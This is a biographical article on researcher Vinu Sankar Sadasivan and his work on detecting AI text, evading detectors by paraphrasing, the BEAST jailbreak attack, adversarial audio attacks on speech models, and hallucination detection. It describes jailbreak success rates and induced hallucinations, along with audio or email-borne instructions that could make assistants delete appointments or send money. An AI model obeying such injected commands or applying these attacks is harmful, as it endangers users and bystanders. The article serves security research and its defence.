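# The career and research of Vinu Sankar Sadasivan

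## Education, research posts and doctorate

Vinu Sankar Sadasivan is a computer scientist who works on the security and safety of AI systems. He completed his doctorate at the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2025 under Soheil Feizi. His best-known papers are about the limits of detecting AI-written text and fast ways to attack language models.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates text by repeatedly predicting the next one. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make an AI system fail. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer places in AI output so that a matching detector can recognise it. A detector of AI-generated content makes a miss when it classifies AI-made content as human, and a false alarm when it classifies human work as AI-generated. Evasion means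 causing misses on purpose, and spoofing means causing false alarms on purpose.

### Studies and internships, 2016–2021

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Sadasivan studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Gandhinagar from July 2016 to July 2020. He graduated with the Director's Silver Medal in his subject. In 2014 he came first in the state of Kerala in the Regional Mathematics Olympiad, and in 2016 he ranked 85th of about 100,000 candidates for KVPY, an Indian government fellowship for science students.

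Between May 2017 and July 2018, Sadasivan spent four research stints in a signal-processing laboratory at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, working under Chandra Seelamantula. Their paper, which appeared at a 2019 biomedical imaging conference, dealt with wireless capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that photographs the gut. They used a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to find abnormalities by classifying small patches of each picture.

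From January to April 2019 Sadasivan was an intern at Microsoft Research India under Harsha Simhadri and Prateek Jain. His work there contributed to a paper on recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Each step depends on the one before it, so long sequences are slow to process even on hardware that can run many operations at once. In *Shallow RNN*, Dennis, Acar and colleagues (2019) split the sequence into blocks, ran an RNN on each block independently and combined the results with a second RNN. If a sequence of 100 steps is split into ten blocks of ten, the longest chain of steps that must run in order falls from 100 to 20. The design could recognise spoken keywords on a chip with a 100 MHz processor and 256 kilobytes of memory, which standard RNNs could not do. In a larger speech system it cut the delay in recognising phonemes,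 the basic sounds of speech, by a factor of 10 to 12 with no loss of accuracy. Sadasivan was fourth of the paper's seven authors.

He spent May to July 2019 in the astronomy department of the California Institute of Technology, on an undergraduate research fellowship under Ashish Mahabal. After graduating, he stayed at IIT Gandhinagar from August 2020 to July 2021 as a junior research fellow with Anirban Dasgupta.

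With Dasgupta he worked on curriculum learning, the practice of showing a model easy training examples first and harder ones later. One established method uses a second, already trained network to score how easy each example is. In *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function*, Sadasivan and Dasgupta (2021) instead tried the standard deviation of an image's pixel values, which takes much less computation. It tends to be high for pictures with many edges or a wide range of colours. They had noticed that networks trained without a curriculum learn images in an order related to this standard deviation. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs, the images that a network learned first had a mean standard deviation of 0.25, and those it learned last had 0.19. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the relation was reversed, with a mean of 0.23 for the images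 learned first and 0.25 for those learned last.

Sadasivan and Dasgupta tested the ordering in both directions on nine combinations of dataset and network. The better direction beat random order in all nine, by an average of about 1.05% in test accuracy. The gain is small, and the better direction varied between datasets. If a low standard deviation marks easy images in one dataset and hard ones in another, it is not really measuring difficulty, and users have to find out which direction to use. They did report a possible guide. In all six datasets, the better direction was the one whose first batch of images had a median pixel value further from that of the whole dataset. But they noticed this pattern in existing results and did not test it on new data.

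### Maryland, Meta and Google DeepMind

Sadasivan moved to Maryland in August 2021 for a combined master's degree and PhD. In *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, his adviser, Feizi, lists his own research themes as robustness, interpretability, hallucination detection, machine unlearning and provenance, several of which recur in Sadasivan's papers. Feizi is an associate professor at Maryland and the founder of RELAI.ai, a startup that works on continual learning for AI agents. He is the last author on all nine Maryland papers in the CV. Several other researchers, including Aounon Kumar, Gaurang Sriramanan and M. Saberi, co-wrote three or more of them.

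In 2023 Sadasivan received Maryland's Kulkarni Fellowship, and the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, named him among roughly the top 1% of its reviewers. He was also a teaching assistant for three courses, including one on the foundations of deep learning. After his papers on text detection and on attacking language models, he was invited to speak on both subjects. He discussed detection at Google Research in November 2023 and at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2024, and attacks at Amazon in April 2024 and at the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2024.

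Sadasivan held two industry posts late in his doctorate. From May to August 2024 he was a research scientist intern at Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory in Paris, where he worked on watermarking under Matthijs Douze and Jakob Verbeek. In September 2024 he joined Google DeepMind in Mountain View as a student researcher under Lun Wang. According to his CV, that post ran until May 2025 and was full-time until January. He worked there on jailbreaks of multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text. A jailbreak is an adversarial attack that gets a model to give answers it was trained to refuse.

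### Two papers on classifiers

Most of Sadasivan's work at Maryland is about generated text and images, but two papers from 2023, which he did not lead, are about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

Researchers have known for about a decade that a change too small for a person to see can flip an image classifier's answer. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) studied the opposite fault, in which the picture changes completely but the answer stays the same. The gradient is the direction in which a model's confidence changes fastest, and a small step at right angles to it leaves the confidence almost unchanged. By chaining such steps, with small corrections, the researchers turned a photograph of a goose into an image that any person would call a Scottish terrier, while a standard network classified it as a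 goose with high confidence throughout. They got the same result for every pairing of five images from unrelated categories.

The route was also simpler than they had reason to expect. For target after target, confidence stayed high along the straight line from the goose to the final image, so the region the network labels "goose" is shaped like a star with a very large number of arms. Confidence collapses just past the tip of an arm. Adversarial training, which hardens a network against small malicious changes, did not remove the blind spots. Hardened networks kept high confidence over a large part of the triangle between a source image and two such endpoints. An algorithm constructed these endpoint images, so the result does not mean that networks label ordinary photographs of terriers as geese. But it is a reason not to treat a classifier's high confidence as a sign that a person would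 label the image the same way.

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, worked on defence. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attacker within a stated budget can lower a model's performance by more than a stated amount. Earlier certificates mostly treated each input on its own. A model that reads a stream, such as sensor readings or market prices, bases each prediction on several past items, and an attacker can save up the budget for the moment that matters, say when a trading program is about to recommend a purchase. Kumar and colleagues considered models that look only at the latest w items, and they added random noise to each item before the model saw it. Their main result is

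|Z − Z_ε| ≤ w · ψ(ε)

where Z is the noise-adding model's average performance on a scale from 0 to 1, Z_ε is its performance under attack, and ε is the average size of the attacker's changes. The function ψ is an upper limit on the total variation distance (a measure from 0 to 1 of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the noisy versions of an original item and an altered one. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) = erf(ε / 2√2σ), where erf is the standard error function. The factor w enters because one altered item can sit in up to w windows and so affect up to w predictions.

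The advance is that the bound does not depend on the length of the stream, whereas related guarantees in reinforcement learning weaken as the stream gets longer, until they guarantee nothing. The size of the window matters a great deal, though. If the changes average a tenth of σ, ψ is about 0.04, so a model with a two-item window can lose at most 8 percentage points of average performance and one with a ten-item window at most 40. At about 25 items the bound reaches 100 points and no longer guarantees anything. More noise would tighten the bound but make the inputs harder to read. In experiments on recognising human activities and spoken keywords, the certificates gave usable guarantees, and smaller windows did better, as the formula predicts. The method also takes little compute, because it needs one noisy copy of each input, while the usual technique averages over about a million.

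### The thesis

Sadasivan defended his thesis on 20 May 2025, according to the department's notice. Feizi chaired the committee. Its other members were Hernisa Kacorri (the dean's representative), Behtash Babadi, David Jacobs, Dinesh Manocha and Abhinav Shrivastava.

*Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI* (Sadasivan, 2025) gathers nearly all of his Maryland research. The thesis begins with the two classifier papers, followed by chapters on detecting AI-generated text and images, which include proposals for better image watermarks. It then covers attacks on language models, including BEAST, a fast attack on text models, and a study of models that take audio as input. The next chapter is about detecting hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. The last research chapter covers CUDA, a way of making unlearnable datasets, which are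 data altered so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary data. Roughly half of the thesis is about breaking existing systems, and the rest is about defences and tools. Sadasivan justifies the attacks with the usual argument in security research, that designers need to know how systems fail before they can make them safer.

Sadasivan's dissertation gained its chapter on multimodal jailbreaking late. In October 2024, seven months earlier, he gave a talk at Maryland under the same title and left the topic to his closing remarks on new approaches and future work (Sadasivan, 2024). His listed field also changed, from "Security and Privacy in AI" in the biography for the talk to "AI Safety" in the biography for the defence.

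Most of these papers have several authors, and the thesis lists each person's contributions. Sadasivan writes that he led the work, formulated the ideas and ran the experiments behind the key results for the papers on which he is first author, including the text-detection paper, BEAST, CUDA and the audio study. He shares first authorship with Cheng on a 2025 paper about paraphrasing AI text to evade detectors. He claims the idea and the main experiments for that paper but not the ablations, which are tests that remove or vary one part of a method at a time.

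His contributions to the remaining papers were narrower. He ran experiments for the streaming paper and ablations for the one on blind spots. For LLM-Check, the hallucination paper, he contributed one of the detectors, based on entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token. In the main study of AI-image detectors, led by Saberi, he ran the spoofing and deepfake experiments. For DREW, a method that uses watermarks to trace where an image came from, he suggested ideas for improving the retrieval algorithm. These details come from his own account, which is consistent with the order of names on the papers. Press coverage, particularly of the image-detector study, can easily give the impression that the work was mainly his.

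### After the doctorate

It is less clear what Sadasivan has done since. In a copy of his home page stored in November 2025, he still called himself a final-year PhD candidate on the job market and a student researcher at Google DeepMind. The page was out of date by then, since he had defended six months earlier and its newest news item was a year old.

The audio study is better evidence. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025), released in July 2025, lists him under both Google DeepMind and Maryland. The March 2026 version, in the proceedings of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists the same affiliations but gives a personal contact address for him and a Google address for Wang. Authors commonly list the institutions where they did the work, so the affiliations fit a student post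 that ended in May 2025 and a later job at DeepMind equally well. The personal address slightly suggests that he had left, though new graduates often use one to stay reachable. No later first-hand source confirms whether he did, so his current post remains unknown.

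## Whether AI-written text can be reliably detected

Sadasivan's best-known work is *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, a paper he and four Maryland colleagues released in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They showed that simple rewording could defeat many detectors and proved a limit on how well any detector can work. An expanded version appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

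### The experiments

The expanded paper covers four kinds of detector: watermark detectors, trained classifiers, zero-shot detectors and retrieval detectors. In the watermark scheme that the researchers mainly studied, the model favours tokens on a "green list", which depends on the preceding token, and the detector counts the green tokens in a text. Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Zero-shot detectors work without such training, using a language model to measure statistical features of a text, such as how predictable each token is. Retrieval detectors compare a text with a database of all the model's previous output. Watermarks and retrieval need the developer's cooperation, and retrieval also requires storing users' conversations, which Sadasivan and colleagues considered a serious privacy problem.

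To test evasion, Sadasivan and his colleagues had a second language model reword the AI text, then ran the detector again. They mainly measured the catch rate, which is the share of AI texts a detector flags when it is set to flag 1% of human texts. The results are dated because the models were released between 2019 and 2023. In the main watermark test, OPT models wrote news passages of about 300 tokens. The detector caught 99.3% of the original passages but only 9.7% after repeated rewording. The catch rate fell below 50% after two rounds of rewording for every combination of model and dataset.

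Rewording is a useful way to evade detection only if the text keeps its meaning and quality. Three crowd workers rated each reworded version of 20 passages on a scale from 1 to 5. For the specialised rewording model, 89% of the ratings for grammar and quality were 4 or 5, as were 70.4% of the ratings for preserved content. The paper's introduction gives the content figure as 77%, but that matches only the second round of rewording. By the fifth round it was 61.4%, and 17.5% of the ratings were 2, meaning that the passage had kept its topic but lost most of its information. A second rewording model scored higher on content, at 83%, but it also made mistakes that would matter to a student, though perhaps not to a spammer. In one sample, a match report on Ireland's under-19 women's football team became a report on Northern Ireland's, and wins over Bulgaria and Greece became wins over Spain and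 Scotland.

The other detectors gave mixed results. On text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, most zero-shot detectors missed the majority of AI passages even before rewording. The best version of DetectGPT, a well-known zero-shot method, caught 59.9% of GPT-2's news passages at first and 8.4% after one rewording. On the same passages, the detection rate of OpenAI's larger trained classifier fell only from 100% to 92.5%. But it caught less than 1% of AI-written articles on subjects such as marketing and cybersecurity, even before rewording. The retrieval detector worked well after one round of rewording, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, after five rounds by an attacker who could see its scores. Spoofing worked against both the watermark and the retrieval detectors.

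### The theorem

Experiments like these show that particular detectors fail against particular attacks, but someone may still build a better detector. The theorem applies to every possible detector, including any not yet invented.

It connects two quantities. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Total variation distance, or TV, also appears in the bound for streaming models, but here it compares AI writing with human writing. For any collection of texts, one can compare the probability that the AI writes something in the collection with the probability that a human does. TV is the largest gap between those probabilities for any collection. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if the two never produce the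 same text. The theorem is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof uses two limits on the catch rate. It can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, because the texts that a detector flags are a collection, and it cannot exceed 1. On a graph of catch rate against false-alarm rate, the best curve within these limits starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees and goes flat when it reaches 1. AUROC is the area under the curve. The region above the best curve is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula above.

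| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column follows from the first step of the proof and is closer to what a school needs to know. Even a detector with a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.995 may miss 9% of AI texts if it is allowed to flag only 1% of human-written ones.

Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that the upper bound cannot be lowered in general. For a given distribution of human writing, they could construct a distribution of AI writing and a detector whose performance exactly matches the bound.

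The theorem sets a ceiling on detector performance for a given distance between human and AI text. It does not give the distance for a real model or prove that the distance will vanish as models improve. The pessimistic conclusion, that even the best detector will end up barely better than guessing, depends on the distance vanishing. The 2023 preprint presented this premise as fact, stating that the distance "diminishes as language models become more sophisticated". The journal version calls it an assumption and adds supporting experiments. In one, the researchers trained small neural networks on synthetic text, for which they could compute the distance, and found that larger networks imitated the text more closely. This is fairly weak evidence about commercial chatbots, which developers train to be useful assistants rather than to write like a typical person.

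A watermark makes AI text different from human text, so the total variation distance (TV) between them can be close to 1, and the theorem then puts almost no limit on detection. If a model rewords the watermarked text, the theorem applies instead to the distance between the model's versions of a passage and the versions people would write. If those are close, a detector that still catches the reworded text must also flag some human writing.

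### Replies from Maryland

The two main replies came from other groups at the same university. Dinesh Manocha, a co-author of the first reply, later sat on Sadasivan's thesis committee. The University of Maryland publicised the rival results together in *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023), which featured both Feizi and Furong Huang, the last author of the first reply.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but thought the conclusion was too pessimistic, because the TV distance grows with the amount of text. Suppose a feature appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of AI sentences, and nothing else separates them. For a single sentence, TV is 0.1 and the highest possible AUROC is about 0.6. For 100 independent sentences, TV is about 0.69 and the highest possible AUROC is 0.95. In general, if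 the distance for one sample is δ, the number of independent samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/δ², so halving the distance quadruples the amount of text needed. Unless the distance is exactly zero, enough text will separate the two sources. Chakraborty and colleagues doubted that it would ever be zero, given how much human writers differ from one another.

Their experiments supported this. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two independent passages from the same source instead of one. Rewording lowered detection performance by about 15%, but detectors still did better on longer texts.

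In the journal version, Sadasivan and colleagues answered that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in one document are related to each other, and a teacher cannot ask a student to write the same assignment several times. A social media account may also mix AI posts with human ones. Chakraborty and colleagues had extended their result to related samples, but that version requires more text.

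*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey from October 2023, traces the debate to Sadasivan's paper and discusses when extra samples are available. An investigator can prompt a chatbot as often as necessary, but a class of students may write essays that closely resemble a model's. The two Maryland papers are mathematically compatible, since the original theorem applies to texts of any length and a longer text has a larger TV. The two groups disagree about which situation matters. Chakraborty and colleagues have the better case for bot accounts with hundreds of posts, and Sadasivan and colleagues for a single essay.

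Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, made a similar argument about length. People and models that reword a text usually keep some of its phrases, so a weak trace of the watermark remains. Suppose 25% of tokens are green in ordinary text and 35% in a watermarked text after rewording. In 200 tokens of the reworded text, 70 would be green instead of the 50 expected by chance, an excess of 3.3 standard deviations. In 800 tokens, 280 would be green instead of 200, an excess of 6.5 standard deviations. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires an excess of about 4.3, so the detector would flag only the longer text.

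They tested this by asking 14 graduate students to remove a watermark from text while keeping its meaning, with gift certificates for the most successful. The detector still found the watermark, but needed about 800 tokens on average at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. When language models did the rewording, the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600.

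These numbers can't be compared directly with the much worse fall from 99.3% to 9.7%, because the tests were different. Sadasivan's passages were about 300 tokens long and went through up to five rounds of rewording, while the main tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues used one round and often longer texts. AUROC is also a more forgiving measure than the share of AI-written text caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also wrote that a sufficiently motivated attacker can defeat a watermark, and that in classrooms a false accusation does serious harm while catching a real case does little for learning.

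Sadasivan and colleagues also describe a more technical objection from Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Language models make their "random" choices with a pseudorandom generator, which computes them from a starting number called a seed. In principle, this restricts a model to a set of texts that a person would almost never write by chance. The true TV is then almost 1, so the theorem puts no real limit on detection. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no practical detector could use this difference, because someone trying to avoid detection can randomise the seed. They proved a second version of the theorem for detectors that run in a feasible amount of time, and its ceiling is only negligibly higher.

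### The "mathematically impossible" reading

The theorem in the 2023 paper means, roughly, that no detector can be reliable on a text if the model writes much like the people whose work the detector must not flag. It does not show that detecting AI text is "mathematically impossible", as a popular summary claims. Detection would be impossible only if the distance between AI and human text were zero, and hopeless in practice only if that distance were very small for texts of the length that people check. The proof does not establish either condition.

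The first preprint encouraged the stronger reading, though. It put the theorem under the heading "Impossibility Results" and claimed in the introduction that the findings indicated "the impossibility of developing reliable detectors in practical scenarios". The journal version keeps the same theorem and proof but presents them more cautiously. It adds a subtitle about stress testing detectors, refers to a "hardness result" in the appendix, and acknowledges that stronger rewording lowers text quality somewhat.

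Some of the publicity relied more on the experiments than on the mathematics. The University of Maryland's *AI Detection Tools are having trouble Detecting Cheaters* (2023) led with the finding that simple rewording often causes detectors to miss AI-written text, and reported Feizi's view that detectors are unreliable in practice. This was a fair account of detectors at the time, but it left open whether better ones could identify reworded text.

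### Newer detectors and a stronger attack

Some later detectors did resist rewording. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including RADAR, which was trained against a rewording model, and Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT. Simple rewording made AI text easier for both to catch, raising RADAR's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.67 to 0.87. The abstract also reports that their catch rates rose by 8.57% and 15.03%, but those figures don't match the paper's main results table, where RADAR's rate rises from 12.4% to 14.0% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 32.3% to 32.6%.

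Detection likely improved in part because a newer model reworded text from older models, replacing their patterns with its own. The rewritten text was much more predictable to a language model, and many zero-shot detectors flag predictable text. The effect may also appear in the 2023 work, where one weak zero-shot method, based on entropy, caught 2.6% of GPT-2's news passages before rewording and 41.1% after.

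Cheng and colleagues then developed a stronger attack, which cut the catch rate by a relative 87.88% on average across the eight detectors. Four of the eight had caught fewer than 20% of AI texts before any attack. The average catch rate fell from about 47% to about 8%. The results for the two watermark schemes are the most informative because they started with the highest catch rates, about 100%, and fell to 13% and 29%.

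Text quality appeared to suffer only slightly. On average, 87% of the rewritten texts scored 4 or 5 out of 5. But the scores came from GPT-4o, a language model, and the 2023 study had shown that a reworded text can read well and still get the facts wrong. The texts were also fairly short, at most about 600 tokens, so watermarks might still survive the stronger attack in long documents. All eight detectors were openly available research systems, so the result gives reason to doubt commercial products but does not measure how well they work.

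### Commercial detectors and false accusations

Companies that sell detectors claim accuracy of 98% for Turnitin, 99% for GPTZero and 99.12% for Copyleaks, according to a guide from Northern Illinois University. The guide also cites a Bloomberg test that found false-alarm rates of at least 1% for GPTZero and Copyleaks. The University of Maryland's *AI Detection* (2024) cites University of Chicago researchers who found accuracy between 50% and 98%, depending on the tool.

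A 1% false-alarm rate can matter a great deal, especially if many users evade the detector. Suppose students used AI for 100 out of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90% of the AI essays. It flags 90 AI essays and 9 honest ones. If rewording reduces the catch rate to 10%, it flags 10 AI essays and the same 9 honest ones, so almost half of the accused students are innocent.

False alarms also affect some groups of writers more than others. The Daily Beast's *AI-Written Homework Is Rising. So Are False Accusations* describes a business student in Belgium, a non-native English speaker, whose instructor told her that a detector had attributed 40% of her paper to AI. She said she had not used AI and did not know how to prove it. The article also cites a 2023 Stanford study that found detectors biased against non-native writers. The theorem helps explain such cases because it applies to any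 group of writers as well as to people in general. If a group's writing is unusually close to a model's, a detector must either miss AI text in that style or flag members of the group.

Sadasivan's comments to the press have mostly been about this problem. He told The Daily Beast that powerful language models had surprised even AI researchers, and that their unregulated use carries a risk of plagiarism. But he thought the hype had pushed schools into using detectors without understanding how they worked or whether they were reliable. He also worried that this would stifle creativity and reinforce biases in the long term. In August 2024 he told the technology site Built In, in remarks the University of Maryland republished, "You cannot completely rely on these tools, especially for sensitive applications".

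These statements are milder than the preprint's language about impossibility. Sadasivan urged care in deploying detectors and did not call for a ban. His advice fits the practice of T. Wade Langer Jr., a humanities professor at the University of Alabama who also spoke to The Daily Beast. Langer still uses detectors, but when one flags an essay, he asks the student about it before drawing any conclusion.

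## Attacks on language models and the detection of their errors

Sadasivan has attacked language models as well as detectors of AI text, causing the models to produce output that breaks their rules or is false. He also helped build a tool for detecting false statements.

### BEAST

BEAST is a program that automatically searches for inputs that make a language model fail. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*. Its main advantage is that it needs only a minute or two on one graphics processor (GPU), while a well-known earlier attack took about 70 minutes, as Sadasivan recalled in a podcast interview posted in February 2025. This speed allowed a university group with few GPUs to try several kinds of attack.

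In his thesis, Sadasivan reports jailbreak success rates of up to about 100% in one to two GPU minutes, and increases of 15% to 30% in hallucination rates. These results are for models of the time, such as Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, both open models from 2023. Vumetric's *BEAST AI needs just a minute of GPU time* (2024), which excerpts The Register's coverage, reports that BEAST jailbroke Vicuna-7B 89% of the time with a limit of one minute per prompt, compared with 46% for the best earlier method.

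Jailbreaks succeeded less often on Llama 2, which the researchers attributed to Meta's safety training. But in the podcast, Sadasivan said that Llama was as easy as other models to make hallucinate. After the attack, it produced warnings that eating watermelon seeds or walking into a wardrobe could be fatal. He concluded that a model mainly resists the attacks its developer trained it to resist.

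### Attacks through sound

In the 2025 audio study, Sadasivan, Feizi and two Google DeepMind researchers tested Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes speech as input. They created noises that made the model output phrases they chose, even when one device played the noise aloud and another recorded it. They assumed full access to the model's internals, and their test had no real wake-word detection or payment passwords, so it did not show that an attacker could take money through a commercial voice assistant. Compressing the recorded audio stopped the attack, although the researchers expected an attacker who knew about this defence to be able to adapt.

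Sadasivan and his coauthors chose sound partly because an audio attack can harm bystanders. An ordinary jailbreak gives its output only to the person who made it, so they considered its potential for widespread harm debatable. A noise in a public place could reach many people's devices and make their assistants delete appointments or send money.

This distinction is useful but not really about sound, since text can also harm bystanders. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes the risk that an attacker hides instructions in an email that someone else's AI assistant will read. A person who jailbreaks a model in private may also use the output to defraud others.

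### Whether to publish attacks

Sadasivan thinks studying attacks becomes more urgent as AI enters critical uses such as healthcare and robotics. In the podcast, he said that academic researchers tell companies about an attack before publishing it, so that the companies have time to adapt. He also mentioned bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses and then train their models on the reports.

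People wrote the first jailbreaks by trial and error, and Sadasivan called automated attacks "more dangerous" because they can do harm on a larger scale. He also thought companies might struggle to keep up if the community of outside attackers outgrew their own. He thought a complete solution was unlikely because nobody has defined exactly which questions a model should refuse. For instance, a filter that blocks the word "bomb" would also block people who use it as slang for something excellent.

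Publication can also help attackers, and more of them can use an attack that needs little computing power. The BEAST team released its code as well as its paper. Advance warning is also useful only if someone can still change the model. A company can update a chatbot on its own servers, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The audio researchers urged caution about releasing audio models openly for this reason. However, anyone with a copy of an open model can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, so a published jailbreak may add little to what they could already do.

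There is good evidence that laboratories use automated attacks to harden their models. Google DeepMind built an internal system that constantly attacks its Gemini models with hidden instructions of the kind found in malicious emails. The company reports that training Gemini on these attacks made them succeed less often, without significantly reducing its performance on normal tasks. Some defences that worked against fixed attacks became much less effective when the attacks adapted to them. The company therefore warned that testing only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security", and that no model is completely immune. Its post about this work mentions neither Sadasivan nor BEAST.

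This is better evidence for building attacks than for publishing them, since a company can keep its attack system private. Publication mainly helps people outside the large laboratories, such as academics checking a company's safety claims and small developers without an attack team. The case for publishing is strongest when the developer has been warned and can still fix the weakness.

### LLM-Check

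Models also hallucinate when nobody is attacking them. Several detection methods compare a model's answers to the same question over many attempts, which is slow. In *LLM-Check*, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of hallucination in a single answer. They reasoned that a model that makes a false statement can often also produce the true one, so its internal calculations may differ between the two.

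LLM-Check runs the question and answer through a language model once and computes several scores. It can use the model that wrote the answer or, if that model is closed, an open substitute.

The first score uses hidden states, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each token at each layer of its calculation. For a text of m tokens, the hidden states at one layer form a matrix H with m columns. The score is

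(1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ log σᵢ

where the σᵢ are the singular values of H, which measure how far the token representations extend in different directions. Dividing by m allows comparison between texts of different lengths.

Another score uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens when it processes the current one. An attention map is a table of the weights that each token gives to itself and to earlier tokens. The weights for later tokens are all zero, so the determinant of the table is simply the product of its diagonal entries. The score for one map is therefore

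(1/m) Σ log aⱼⱼ

where aⱼⱼ is the weight that token j gives to itself. In one example, a passage about the television programme "The Ballad of Big Al" wrongly called it "The Song of Big Al". The average logarithm was −5.85 for the true title and −5.42 for the false one, which means that the typical weight rose from about 0.29% to 0.44%.

Sadasivan's detector uses the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. If the possible tokens have probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

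−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If both probabilities are 0.5, it is 0.69 nats. The detector averages the entropy over the answer and treats a high average as a sign of hallucination.

Averaging entropy over many tokens can hide a short error. If 95 tokens have an entropy of 0.33 and five in a row have 0.69, the average for all 100 is only 0.35. A second version therefore computes the average in overlapping windows and keeps the highest value, which would be 0.69 here with five-token windows.

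### How well it worked

The researchers tested these scores on several datasets. In one, people had marked the hallucinations in passages written by language models, and the detector had no reference documents. In another, a language model had inserted errors into correct passages, and the detector did have references. AUROC here compares passages that contain a hallucination with passages that do not. These are the results with Llama 2:

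| Score | AUROC, human-marked errors | Caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC, inserted errors | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.72 | 15% | 0.70 | 12% |
| Hidden states | 0.58 | 12% | 0.51 | 4% |
| Entropy, whole answer | 0.54 | 3% | 0.74 | 26% |
| Entropy, highest window | 0.57 | 3% | 0.77 | 34% |

Attention did best on the human-marked errors, and entropy did best on the inserted ones. A likely reason is that an inserted word disturbs the probabilities of the text around it, whereas a real hallucination contains a word to which the model gave a high probability. If so, entropy works less well on errors that a model generates itself.

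In the entropy results for the human-marked passages, the paper lists identical AUROCs, accuracies and catch rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same figures to two decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

On the same passages, INSIDE, which compares the hidden states of several answers, had an AUROC of 0.59. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against others from the same model, had 0.50. SelfCheckGPT was not at its best here because the researchers ran it with Llama 2, and its developers had got their best results with GPT-3. On SelfCheckGPT's own dataset of 1,908 sentences, the researchers used a different measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. The attention score reached 0.80 and SelfCheckGPT reached 0.73. Guessing would also score about 0.73, because 73% of those sentences contained hallucinations.

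In a third test, on summaries of news articles by four other models, the best overall AUROC was only 0.58.

LLM-Check's clearest advantage is speed. The attention score took 0.22 seconds per example and entropy took 0.23, compared with 75.87 for SelfCheckGPT and 97.64 for INSIDE, both of which must generate extra answers. The claimed 450-fold speedup is relative to INSIDE.

Even the attention score is too weak to use alone. If one answer in ten contained a hallucination, a detector that caught 15% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5% of the other answers would be wrong about three of every four answers it flagged. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledged that catch rates at low false-alarm rates need to improve. They suggested using LLM-Check as a quick first screen, then checking flagged answers against outside sources.

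### Confident falsehoods

Entropy measures confidence, and a model can be confident about something false. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace and 0.1 to Honolulu, the correct answer, the entropy is 0.33 nats. It would be the same if the probabilities were swapped.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a paper from February 2025, found that language models can hallucinate with high certainty on questions they are able to answer correctly. Such errors are common. In *HACK* (2025), they made up between 9% and 43% of hallucinations on such questions, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

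Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the problem extends to hidden states. They gave two open models 12,293 factual prompts each and sorted the wrong answers by how strongly they depended on the name in the prompt. Some errors come from real associations. Obama studied in Chicago, for example, so a model may link him with the city and say he was born there. Others are closer to blind guesses about obscure people. For Llama 3, existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the guesses but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the errors from real associations. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, which it does both in true answers and in errors from real associations.

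The associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular, so people may often encounter this kind of error, which detectors miss. These results come from short factual completions and may differ for the longer passages in LLM-Check.

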